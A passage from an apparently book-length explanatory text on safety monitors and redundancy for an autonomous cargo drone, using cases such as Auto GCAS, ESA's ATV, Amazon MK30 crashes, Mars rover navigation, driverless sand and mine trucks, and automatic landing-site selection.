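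The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* goes further, stating that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain. Confirming that figure would require a list of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the list of rescues, and both organisations helped develop the system. The rescues are still strong evidence that the design works, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up.

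Auto GCAS has three priorities, in order: do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment to act, so that pilots can fly low on purpose. The cargo drone does not need to fly close to hillsides, so its monitor can act earlier and more gently. But the drone has a worse map, and both systems rely on satellite positioning.

Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that NASA's work on this system led to the ASTM standard. They expanded the approach from one terrain monitor to several monitors, including ones for airspace boundaries and forced landings.

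### The separate computer on Europe's cargo ship

The European Space Agency used a similar design to protect the International Space Station. Its Automated Transfer Vehicle flew cargo there five times between 2008 and 2015 and docked without a pilot. Three identical computers running the same software controlled the normal approach and checked one another. This protected the spacecraft if one computer broke, but a software error would have affected all three.

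ESA's *ATV technology for managing malfunctions* explains that the ordinary checks also shared some of their hardware. The ship therefore carried another set of computers, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, with different software and separate sensors. ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre* adds that the unit's manoeuvre used its own thrusters.

If the unit detected a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it cut off the normal system, backed the ship away and turned it towards the Sun so that its solar panels could keep generating power. ESA reports that the ship's computers held about a million lines of code in total, but only the monitoring unit ran "Category A" software, the strictest class. Run-time assurance is meant to save work in this way, by holding only the monitor to the strictest standard, even on a ship where a collision could have killed the station's crew.

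In March 2008, controllers deliberately triggered the escape manoeuvre on the first ATV, and ESA reported that the monitoring unit commanded the ship as expected. The test showed that the manoeuvre worked, but not how many kinds of bad approach the unit would have recognised. No ATV appears to have needed the manoeuvre in a real emergency. The station's crew could also order an abort, so the unit never had to replace people completely.

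The ATV's designers had one advantage over the drone's, because the ship could nearly always back away from the station safely and then wait for instructions. A drone that climbs away from the clearing can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

### How shared failures limit a second system

The earlier example of two separately written programs showed that even a small overlap between failures undoes most of the gain from redundancy. If two systems, or channels, each fail with probability p and share a portion β of their failures, the chance that both fail is

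βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and shares 10% of its failures with the other. Both channels then fail together from shared failures at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 uses. Unrelated failures coincide in fewer than 1 in a million uses, so they add little to the total.

| Shared portion of failures | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
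|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 10,000 |

When some causes can make every channel fail at once, adding a third channel of the same kind improves reliability by almost nothing. Reducing the share of failures that have such common causes from 10% to 1% makes a pair of channels about nine times more reliable.

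This puts the earlier landing example in doubt. If the monitor shares the landing program's camera and misses 10% of errors instead of 1%, a program that fails once in 500 attempts causes one bad landing in every 5,000 attempts, which is ten times the tolerable rate.

Engineers have to estimate what portion of failures a new pair of systems will share, because they can't look it up. For hardware, they use checklists about shared power, location, maintenance and design. For software, they have only a few experiments to base an estimate on.

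### Programs and networks that make the same mistakes

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known of these experiments in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

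The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder, and programmers who had never met made mistakes on the same ones.

In the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. The pair's failure rate was still only a fiftieth of a single program's, which implies that a program shared about 2% of its failures with the other. The programs were small student projects, so the 2% figure can't be applied to a landing system. Even so, separate teams should expect a much smaller gain than they would calculate by multiplying their programs' failure rates.

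The errors of neural networks may overlap more, since developers often train them on similar data. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared the errors of image-recognition networks with those of people on the same pictures. Networks with quite different structures tended to fail on the same images, while networks and people shared errors only slightly more often than chance would predict. So a second network is a poor check on the first, and a person looking at the same picture may catch errors that the second network misses.

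A 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found similar overlap. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A language model answering questions is very different from a drone judging a clearing, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better network, or one from another supplier, will make different mistakes.

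A laser that measures slope is a more promising second system for checking the landing spot than another camera network. Its errors come from reflections, dust and vegetation, which testers can introduce deliberately. Testing the laser on cases the landing program got wrong also directly measures how many of those mistakes the two systems share.

### How much credit standards give for independence

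When two independent systems guard against the same harm, safety standards reduce the level of care required for each by a limited amount. The standards don't multiply failure rates for software.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. A designer can divide a level D requirement between two systems at level B, between one at level C and one at level A, or between one at level D and one under ordinary quality management. If one system does the normal work and the other monitors it, the monitor should get the higher level.

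ARP4754B, the 2023 edition of the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, gives less credit for a second system. Its development assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. For a catastrophic failure, two independent functions can both meet level B, or one can meet level A and the other the level that its own failure would require, but no lower than C.

Both attach conditions:

- **Sufficient on its own.** Under ISO 26262, each system must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself. A laser that checks only slope can't share responsibility for obstacles.
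- **No shared cause.** Designers have to look for anything that could defeat both systems, including power, wiring, temperature, sensors and common software. Two copies of the same program normally earn no reduction.
- **Different requirements.** Aviation distinguishes independent functions from independently developed parts. If two teams program the same wrong landing rule, their parts are independent but the function still fails.
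- **Hardware targets stay.** Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262 does not relax the limit on random hardware failures for the whole.

Run-time assurance is hard to reconcile with the aviation rule. F3269-21 allows a complex function without any conventional evidence, whereas ARP4754B requires at least level C from every function that contributes to a catastrophic failure. The US military standard is also strict, since a single monitor leaves the landing program at criticality index 1. A designer who wants to use an unverified network for a step that could kill someone therefore has to agree with the authority on which approach applies, preferably before building the drone.

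### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Oregon. The first cut its motors 66 m above the ground and the second at 56 m, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. A fall from 66 m takes less than four seconds, so no supervisor could have prevented either crash.

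The software had registered the drones as already on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US accident investigators' record, gives the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication after a recent software update. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the laser sensors more prone to errors in rain. But the investigators' final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. So the faulty reading is much better established than the claim that rain contributed to it.

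The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, each of which closed a switch when it touched the ground. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon had dropped the prongs from the MK30. One said that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. If so, the two open switches would have overridden the laser, and the motors would probably have kept running.

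Amazon called the report misleading, saying it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor. It is unknown why Amazon removed the prongs, though Bloomberg noted that engineers often remove parts they consider redundant to save cost and weight. After the crashes, Amazon said it used several sensor inputs so that one wrong laser reading could no longer cause an accident. That fix suggests that a single wrong reading could previously cause a crash, regardless of the drone's other sensors.

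The four minutes between the crashes also matter, because drones with the same software aren't independent, and a fault that brings one down can bring down the next. In October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, one shortly after the other. An operator that loses a drone without knowing why should ground the rest.

For step 10, stopping the rotors, the cargo drone could require both a low laser height and a closed switch in the landing gear. This makes a shutdown in flight much less likely but a failure to stop on the ground more likely. If each sensor misses a real landing once in 1,000 times, requiring both leaves the rotors turning after about 2 landings in 1,000. Nobody can undo a shutdown at 66 m. Rotors still turning on the ground are also dangerous when recipients are waiting, but the recipients can see and hear them, and the supervisor can tell people to stay away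 if the link works.

### What a second system costs

Each additional monitor brings more false alarms. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex one, partly because simple ones are easier to verify. But if a delivery drone has five monitors and each wrongly ends 1% of deliveries, about 5% of deliveries fail. Operators may then be tempted to widen the monitors' limits until the alarms stop, which would also remove some of the protection.

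Extra equipment also takes up payload. Suppose that a laser and a small computer weigh 350 g and draw 15 W. A two-hour mission uses 30 Wh, which requires about 150 g of battery at 200 Wh/kg. The total of 500 g is a tenth of the load for a drone that could otherwise carry 5 kg, so the drone needs 11% more flights to deliver the same supplies. The equipment must therefore reduce the risk of each flight by more than 10% to make the whole service safer. A good landing monitor does this easily, but a second copy of a reliable part may not.

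The recovery can cause an accident. In February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's "safe contingent landing" with a cart in the delivery area and another drone overhead. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the outcome as a collision with terrain or an object, with substantial damage. In such a landing, according to FLYING, the drone scans its surroundings for a clear spot. The recovery therefore depends on software almost as complex as the software it replaces. The older edition of F3269 advised designers to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable.

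Designers therefore have to test what happens when the monitor intervenes and nothing is wrong with the drone. If a termination system wrongly cuts the motors once in 200 hours, it destroys five drones in 1,000 hours. The tolerable rate over the forest was two in 1,000 hours, so the drone would miss its target even if nothing else failed. A monitor that wrongly turns the drone back towards the middle of its route once in 200 hours delays the flight by a few seconds each time.

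## Travelling without maps, signals or marked routes

Many of the cargo drone's monitors check its estimated position against the edge of the route, the height of the ground or the distance home. An error in that estimate can make all these monitors fail at once. The drone therefore needs a correct position estimate before it can follow a path, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, or calculate whether the wind will let it get home.

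### Finding a position without satellites

Satellite positioning normally locates a drone to within a few metres. If a hill blocks the signal or someone jams it, the drone has to estimate its current position from its last known one. Airspeed and a compass heading aren't enough for this, because an unnoticed wind of 5 m/s would carry the drone 18 km off course in an hour.

Inertial navigation uses sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. A computer adds up the acceleration to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position, so a small constant error in measured acceleration grows quickly:

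position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, plausible for a cheap sensor, puts the estimated position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Errors in measured rotation make this worse.

Visual odometry software tracks rocks, trees or other features from one camera image to the next to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. The error grows roughly in proportion to the distance travelled. With an error of 1%, a drone flying 72 km to a clearing would end up 720 m away from it, possibly too far to see it.

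Terrain matching removes the accumulated error by comparing camera pictures with satellite images, or a profile of measured heights with an elevation map. If the drone drifts by 1% of the distance flown and can tolerate an error of 50 m, it needs a match every 5 km, or about every four minutes. Water, snow and unbroken forest have few features to match. A high-confidence match with the wrong hillside is worse than no match, because it replaces a small position error with a large one.

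The Perseverance rover has been able to find its own position on Mars without human help since February 2026. According to *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), an announcement by NASA JPL, which runs the rover, visual odometry could misjudge its position by up to 35 m on long drives. The rover sometimes stopped early because it might have been near a hazard, then waited a day or more for people to send its position. Now it can stop, photograph its surroundings and match them to an orbital map, which takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 cm.

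In tests on pictures from 264 earlier stops, the software found the right place every time. By the rule of three, that still allows up to one wrong match in 88. The rover runs the calculation at least twice because its phone-type processor has some faulty memory. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the first operational use, in which one run failed a memory check and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation protects against corrupted memory but not a misleading landscape, since every run compares the same pictures with the same map.

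Featureless ground also makes visual odometry less reliable. The rover's software succeeds 99.83% of the time, but in late 2024 it failed 34 times along one featureless 75 m stretch. That stretch made up less than 0.2% of the distance driven by December 2025 but produced 42% of all the failures, so the average success rate is a poor predictor of how well the software will work on the next stretch of ground.

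After two of these drives stopped with faults, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 m without moving it forward. Relaxing the check this way was sensible because they had worked out how much harm could happen between measurements.

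A helicopter in flight can't simply stop, as a rover can, when it loses track of its movement. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, navigated with a downward-facing camera, motion sensors and a laser altimeter, and the signal delay meant nobody could intervene. On its sixth flight, in May 2021, one lost image caused all the later ones to have the wrong timestamps. The helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees but landed about 5 m from its target.

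The Mars helicopter Ingenuity made its 72nd and last flight on 18 January 2024. JPL's investigation concluded that the navigation software had probably found too few visible features on smooth, steep sand ripples. The helicopter came down with too much sideways speed, and the hard landing broke its rotor blades. The mission had planned for five flights at most, so running navigation unchecked was reasonable for a cheap demonstrator with nobody nearby. A drone that flies towards waiting people needs a second source of speed data, such as a radar that measures speed over the ground without relying on visible features.

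### Choosing the path

People still decide where the Perseverance rover goes, but it chooses its own route. As of October 2024, it had completed about 90% of its travel autonomously, compared with 6.2% for the older Curiosity rover, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

Maimone and colleagues also give a figure of over 90%, but their breakdown by driving mode gives a lower one, and they don't explain the difference. Of the distance driven up to December 2025, the rover covered 75% in the mode that steers around obstacles, 23% in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any hazards its cameras find, and under 1% in a mode that watches for obstacles but stops instead of going around them. The 75% figure is better for deciding which steps can run without a person, though even in that mode human planners can mark areas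 the rover must avoid.

Human planners usually set waypoints for the Perseverance rover no more than 100 m apart. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, set them instead. Claude is a vision-language model, which interprets pictures as well as text, and it used orbital images and slope data. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026) reports that the rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

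Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Such a test can catch an impossible command, but it can catch a route through soft sand only if the virtual terrain includes the sand. The rover's software also evaluated different paths during the second drive, so the rover's safety did not depend only on the model's waypoints.

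Two successful drives are very little evidence about the planner. Even a planner that failed on three drives in four would have a 6% chance of succeeding twice in a row. The order of work is more useful to the cargo drone's operator. Software proposes a route, and people and a simulator check it while the vehicle is parked, so a mistake by the model at that point causes a delay.

### Obstacles that are not on the map

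Perseverance can look for hazards up to 50 feet (15 m) ahead, according to Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025). At its average pace of about 93 m an hour, the rover takes about ten minutes to cover that distance, and the drone takes less than a second. This difference is a large part of why a rover with a modest computer can avoid rocks without human help, while a fast drone needs to see much farther ahead.

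Two Amazon delivery drones hit an obstacle that their operator didn't know about on 1 October 2025, in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the US accident investigators' files, gives the sequence for the first drone:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
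| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre, 2 km away |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |

The next scan was due around midday. A second drone hit the same crane at about 09:58, according to the NTSB Reports entry on that aircraft. The first drone had taken about 100 seconds from departure to impact. If the second took as long, it left about seven minutes after the first crashed. Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire on the ground.

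AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon concluded "there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology, and promised to change its procedures for moving obstacles. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) says the cause could have been either a failure of the autonomous systems or a gap in pre-flight planning. The investigators' factual report gives no probable cause.

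Amazon's explanation seems incomplete. The air was calm and visibility was 10 miles (16 km), so conditions were nearly ideal for a camera. If nothing on the drones malfunctioned, apparently no on-board check could reliably detect a crane at cruising height. The only check would have been the rooftop scan, which couldn't detect a crane that workers raised half an hour later.

Nobody scans the forest twice a day to update the cargo drone's map, so the map may lack a new mast or power line. A monitor that compares the drone's position with the map will miss both, so the drone needs a sensor that detects obstacles ahead. With the earlier figures of 1.5 seconds to react and a turning radius of 71 m, the drone needs about 80 m to move 20 m sideways to avoid a mast. A power line may stretch across the whole route, so the drone has to turn through a quarter circle, which takes about 100 m.

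Sensors can often detect a mast at those distances, but they may not detect a thin wire until the drone is much closer. The simplest remedy is to fly higher than any wire is likely to hang. If the drone needs to fly below that height, the operator should inspect that part of the route first or slow the drone down.

### Sand trucks on unmarked roads

Atlas Energy Solutions' driverless sand trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, come closer than most vehicles to travelling without prepared routes. On 31 March 2026, the company was running 28 of them on 15 routes. They had carried about 7,000 loads and more than 450,000 tons of sand, according to company figures in IMPO's *Atlas Energy to Quadruple Its Frac Sand-Hauling Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026).

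Kodiak's chief executive gives larger totals in NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026): nearly 30,000 loads and more than 58,000 paid driverless hours by the end of September 2026. The load count probably covers all Kodiak's customers and includes deliveries with a driver on board, so it isn't comparable with the Atlas figure. The driverless hours have more than doubled since March but are still reported without a failure count.

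These roads are private, but in Truck News' *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin*, Kodiak's chief of staff, Lauren Harper, says that the trucks don't run on a closed course. The roads are narrow, carry two-way traffic and have no lane lines. She says a detailed map is impossible "because it's changing all the time". Trucks pass within inches of each other, often with ditches on either side, and people and cattle also use the roads. Kodiak has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but FreightWaves' *Atlas grows Kodiak driverless truck fleet to 100 rigs* (2026) also reports that the trucks can run in mixed two-way traffic.

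Kodiak says its trucks need no remote monitor, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*. But people still help remotely, since MarketBeat (2025) reports that a software update cut the need for remote assistance by 53%. These statements can both be true if a truck that can't proceed stops and sends a request for help. That works for a blocked road but not for an oncoming truck. If two trucks approach each other, each travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s², they need 90 m between them to stop. A remote supervisor who took five seconds to react would add 150 m.

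These trucks therefore have no human check of their own on collision avoidance. They have redundant steering, braking and power, which Harper says a contractor adds after the customer buys the truck. Those systems keep a truck controllable after a part fails, but can't correct software that misjudges the width of the road. The truck's radar, cameras and laser sensors can compensate for one another's weaknesses, though how independently they check one another depends on how the software combines them. The driver of the other truck, if it has one, is a further safeguard that Kodiak doesn't control.

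The trucks also have more support than the cargo drone. They load at two depots about 90 minutes apart and deliver to staffed well sites, and a truck that breaks down can usually wait for a mechanic.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Mines have run driverless haul trucks for much longer, mainly by installing their own infrastructure. In the iron-ore mines of Western Australia, a control system assigns each truck a path on a surveyed road map. Satellite receivers with local corrections track the trucks to within centimetres. A site radio network carries their instructions, and a truck stops if it loses the network. Crewed vehicles that enter the area carry trackers, and access rules keep everyone else out.

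| Support | Sand trucks | Mine haul trucks | Cargo drone en route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the route | No detailed map, since the roads change | Surveyed, and updated as the mine changes | Coarse or outdated |
| Other traffic | Mixed, in both directions | Tracked, with restricted access | Whatever the drone detects |
| Remote staff | Help on request | Control room | Supervisor, while the link holds |
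| Response to a problem | Stop and wait | Stop and wait | Fly on, or land among trees |

This support can also fail. In August 2014, a driverless haul truck turned into the path of a crewed water cart at a Western Australian mine, and the two collided. The truck was following a path assigned by the mine's control system, but the water cart's driver did not know about it. In its report, the state regulator criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in that system.

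The truck's own sensors didn't prevent the crash, even though the mine had excluded most other traffic. An accurate position is of little use to a vehicle if someone nearby is working from a different plan. This is an argument for treating every change to the cargo drone's route as a new version that staff check before take-off, even small ones that look harmless.

Mine trucks' records are also weak evidence for the sand trucks or the drone, which travel without access gates to keep others away.

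### Detecting other aircraft

The drone can't keep other aircraft out of the airspace above the forest, and a radio receiver misses gliders and light aircraft that don't broadcast their position, so a second system has to detect them.

The drone's best escape from a light aircraft is usually to descend. If it is flying 100 m above the ground, over trees 20 m tall, dropping to 40 m at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds, and detection and decision take another 2. At the earlier closing speed of 70 m/s, the sensor has to find the aircraft when it is about 1 km away.

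At that distance, an aircraft with an 11 m wingspan covers about 28 pixels of a camera picture that is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees. Its fuselage, seen head-on, covers only about four. When two aircraft are on steady collision courses, the direction from one to the other stays constant, so the approaching aircraft hardly moves in the picture until it is close. Software that looks for moving dots can therefore miss an aircraft on a collision course.

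Radar can detect other aircraft in haze and at night, but it adds weight and uses power. Microphones are lighter and pick up sound from every direction. The delivery company Zipline uses them on its drones, and in 2023 the American aviation regulator allowed the company to fly beyond the pilot's sight without people on the ground watching the sky. Sound from 1 km away takes about three seconds to arrive, and an aircraft flying at 50 m/s moves 150 m in that time. Noise from the drone's own motors also makes other aircraft harder to detect, especially gliders, which make hardly any sound.

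Under SORA's guidance for the drone's air risk class, ARC-b, the operator should be able to detect roughly half of the aircraft that come near. This fairly low standard makes sense only because such encounters are rare. A system that detects half of the aircraft and always avoids those it detects halves the risk of collision, which would be far from enough near a busy airfield.

Detecting another aircraft doesn't guarantee a safe escape. In Amazon's February 2025 landing test, the MK30 detected the drone overhead. According to Adam Report (2025), a blog that reposted the investigators' text, the MK30 then descended and struck a cart that the testers had placed below. After coming to rest, it made an unplanned climb, started to oscillate and hit the ground.

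The equivalent for the cargo drone is descending to avoid a light aircraft and hitting a tree. The escape manoeuvre needs a minimum height, which a separate terrain monitor should enforce. If the drone can't avoid both the aircraft and the trees, it should hit the trees, because nobody is on board the drone.

### Wind and soft ground

A drone can estimate the wind by comparing its movement through the air with its movement over the ground. The wind then determines how long the round trip takes:

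total time = 2 × distance × airspeed ÷ (airspeed² − wind speed²)

At an airspeed of 20 m/s, flying the 72 km route out and back takes 120 minutes in still air, 128 minutes with a steady 5 m/s wind along the route, and 160 minutes with a 10 m/s wind. The total is the same whichever leg has the headwind, but a headwind on the return leg is more dangerous.

With a 10 m/s tailwind, the drone reaches the clearing in 40 minutes, but flying back against the wind takes two hours. If its battery lasts 150 minutes, it has to turn round after 67.5 km, two and a half minutes before the clearing, to get home. A monitor that reserves only as much energy for the return as the outbound flight used would let it continue. Many consumer drones turn for home automatically when the battery runs low, which works for a short flight but not for this one unless the calculation includes the wind.

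The wind estimate also depends on the drone's position, so jamming the satellite signal could disable both the navigation and the energy monitor unless the drone can measure its ground speed some other way. Even a correct estimate describes only the wind the drone has met so far. An operator can allow for a stronger headwind on the return than the drone measured on the way out, but this would mean cancelling some deliveries.

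Ground vehicles face a similar problem with soil, because its strength is hard to judge from images. In late 2024, planners for the Perseverance rover expected an easy climb up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground the rovers had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that the soil was much looser than expected and the rover repeatedly stopped with faults. It reached the top only after planners tried driving it across the slope and backwards, towards firmer ground with exposed rocks.

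On another slope, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, so 100 m of wheel travel moved the rover less than 6 m. The science team gave up on that site. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually stopped trying to free it, according to R&D World.

A rover can measure wheel slip as it drives and stop before it digs itself in. This check works well without a person if the vehicle moves slowly and can back out the way it came. A loaded truck may already be stuck by the time its wheels start to spin, so its operator also has to restrict routes after heavy rain.

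### Verdicts for the cargo drone

Four steps of the outbound flight, and the route entry that precedes them, now look like this:

| Step | Verdict | What provides the check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Enter the route and flight limits | Human check | Staff compare the route with recent images while the drone is parked | An obstacle that appears afterwards |
| 4. Stay on the route and above the terrain | Redundant check | Terrain matching checks the satellite position, and a forward sensor looks for obstacles | Unbroken forest with no satellite signal; thin wires |
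| 5. Choose a cruise speed for the wind | Unchecked | Nothing, as long as step 7 has its own check | A wasted trip |
| 6. Keep clear of other aircraft | Redundant check | A radio receiver and a camera or microphones, with an automatic escape | A glider without a transmitter |
| 7. Turn back if energy or weather falls short | Redundant check | A separate battery measurement and a return estimate that includes wind | A sudden change of wind near the turning point |

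Step 4 needs separate additions for locating the drone and detecting obstacles, because knowing the drone's exact position wouldn't reveal a new mast, and even a perfect obstacle sensor couldn't show that the drone was in the wrong valley. Flying height also affects step 6, since at 100 m the drone clears most masts and wires but is more likely to meet a low-flying aircraft than at 50 m. Over a forest that has no known power lines but is occasionally crossed by light aircraft, an operator could reasonably fly lower if someone has inspected the route recently enough to trust that there are no new wires.

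## Loading, landing, handing over cargo and setting off again

The cargo drone needs more checks at the start and end of its trip than in between, because people work within reach of the rotors, the worst mistakes are irreversible, and the clearing may have changed since staff chose it.

The US Marine Corps divided the work along these lines with the K-MAX, an uncrewed helicopter that carried supplies to outposts in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014. The autopilot flew most of the route while an operator at the base watched and could override it, according to Press Herald's *Cargo drone makes debut in Afghanistan* (2012). Departure and delivery required more people. According to FlightGlobal, one Marine climbed into the cockpit to start the helicopter, a second sent it off from a control station, and a third, at the outpost, steered it over the landing zone with a games controller.

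### Weighing and securing the load

Staff can weigh the drone on the pad before it flies. Suppose it weighs 20 kg empty and carries a 5 kg load. If someone packs the load 10 cm off centre, the loaded drone's centre of gravity moves by 2 cm (5 × 10 ÷ 25). With legs 1 m apart, one side then carries 13 kg and the other 12 kg. Staff need separate scales under the legs to detect this, because a single scale under the whole drone measures only the total weight.

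Cargo of the right weight in the right place can still fall off. A gust can briefly load the straps with several times the cargo's weight. If the designer allows for three times the weight of a 5 kg cargo, staff can hang another 10 kg from the loaded latch before the flight, which tests the latch and straps together in under a minute. A strap that rubs against a sharp edge may pass this test and fail an hour later, so someone still has to look at the straps.

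### Inspecting a truck that has no driver

Truck drivers inspect their vehicles before and after each trip and help the police with roadside inspections. FreightWaves' *Robot trucks get their own safety inspection treatment* points out that a truck without a driver can't offer that help. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets truck inspection standards in North America, therefore designed an enhanced inspection for driverless trucks. Trained employees of the trucking company inspect the truck before it leaves and at set intervals on the way, and it is not allowed to depart with any defect.

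The inspectors take a 40-hour course and a written and practical exam. According to slides from CVSA (2024), ten sections of the standard cover the vehicle and one covers how the cargo is secured. FreightWaves reports that a pre-trip inspection takes about 40 minutes, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the result is valid for 24 hours. Kodiak says it was the first company to try the procedure.

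In return, the police stop the truck less often. While driving, it signals to them that it has passed inspection, that its driving system works and that it is inside its operating domain. Transport Topics reports that the truck can then bypass fixed inspection sites, and that officers would inspect it at the roadside only if they saw an imminent hazard or were investigating a crash.

Driverless trucks still get this human check because drivers used to inspect the truck as well as drive it. Software took over the driving, but few trucks have a sensor that can detect a frayed strap or a crack in the frame. The company now inspects its own trucks, and it has a conflict of interest because an employee who finds a defect delays a delivery. Random police checks did not have this problem, so regulators should probably keep some of them.

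The cargo drone needs a similar but shorter inspection. A 40-minute inspection before every two-hour mission would cut the number of deliveries by a quarter. Staff could do a full inspection once a day and spend five minutes checking the propellers, legs, latch and straps before each flight, because every trip includes a landing on rough ground that could damage them.

### How software picks a landing spot

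At step 8, the drone hovers over the clearing and looks for a place to land. Software for this usually works roughly as follows:

1. A laser measures the distance to thousands of points on the ground, and the software turns them into a height map.
2. For each patch as large as the landing gear, the software fits a flat plane to the points. The tilt of the plane gives the slope, and the distance of the points from the plane gives the roughness.
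3. It rejects any patch with an obstacle that the rotors or body could hit.
4. It compares successive scans or pictures and rejects patches close to anything that moves.
5. It ranks the remaining patches, for example by how far they are from people and how easily the drone could climb away.

In a 2012 paper, Sebastian Scherer, Lyle Chamberlain and Sanjiv Singh of Carnegie Mellon University described a full-size helicopter that landed at unprepared sites in much the same way. Their software quickly searched for level patches, then placed a model of the helicopter on the measured ground to work out how its landing gear would rest.

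The limits have to allow for measurement errors. Suppose the drone can land on a slope of up to 10 degrees, which is a rise of about 18 cm across its 1 m landing gear. If the measured height on each side can be wrong by 3 cm, in opposite directions, an 18 cm rise may look like 12 cm. The software should therefore reject any measured slope above about 7 degrees.

The drone's height also affects which obstacles its laser can detect. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they hit the ground about 10 cm apart from a height of 30 m and can miss a 10 cm stone. From 10 m, they hit 3.5 cm apart. The drone can pick a landing spot from 30 m, but it should scan again at 10 m, while it can still climb away.

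### What the scan can't see

**Soft ground** looks the same as firm ground in a laser scan. The simplest remedy is to give the drone wide feet. On four round plates, each 15 cm across, the loaded drone presses on the soil about a fifth as hard as a standing adult does, so the recipients can test the ground by walking on it and mark a good spot with a cloth. This human check is useful and requires no training, but the drone still has to scan the spot they choose.

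Wires are hard to detect because a wire 1 cm thick fits easily between laser points 10 cm apart. Poles are much easier to see, so the software or the supervisor can look for poles and avoid any spot between two of them.

Dust can hide the ground from people as well as sensors. In May 2015, a crewed Marine Corps Osprey, which tilts its rotors upwards to land vertically, was descending towards a landing zone in Hawaii. According to *Billows of Dust, a Sudden 'Pop' and an Osprey Falls* (2016), dust hid the aircraft completely when it was within metres of the ground. The Osprey rose out of the cloud, hovered for a few seconds and then fell, killing two Marines and injuring the other 20 people on board. The drone can pause at about 5 m to check whether its rotors raise dust, and leave if they do.

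An accurate position doesn't solve the dust problem, because satellite positioning shows where a load will land but not whether a recipient has walked there. In tests before it went to Afghanistan, the K-MAX dropped cargo automatically in dust so thick that people on the ground couldn't see the helicopter. *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road*, from the US Navy's aircraft command (NAVAIR), reports that the officer in charge considered this safe and accurate. That may well be true among trained Marines who know where to stand.

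A child who is standing still when the drone scans the clearing may start running as it lands. At 3 m/s, the child would cover 9 m in the three seconds the drone takes to descend the last 3 m. Half the drone's span adds 1.5 m, so everyone has to be at least 10.5 m from the landing spot when the drone passes a height of 3 m. At that distance, the software doesn't need to predict what anyone will do. If the clearing is too small for a circle of that radius, the drone shouldn't land there.

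### AACUS and the helicopters that followed

The best-known trials of automatic landing at unprepared sites tested the US Navy's Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), a kit of sensors and software that fits different helicopters. Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia hosted a prototype demonstration in February 2014 and the final demonstration in December 2017. The kit used lasers and cameras to avoid obstacles and evaluate the landing zone, according to Defence Online (2018).

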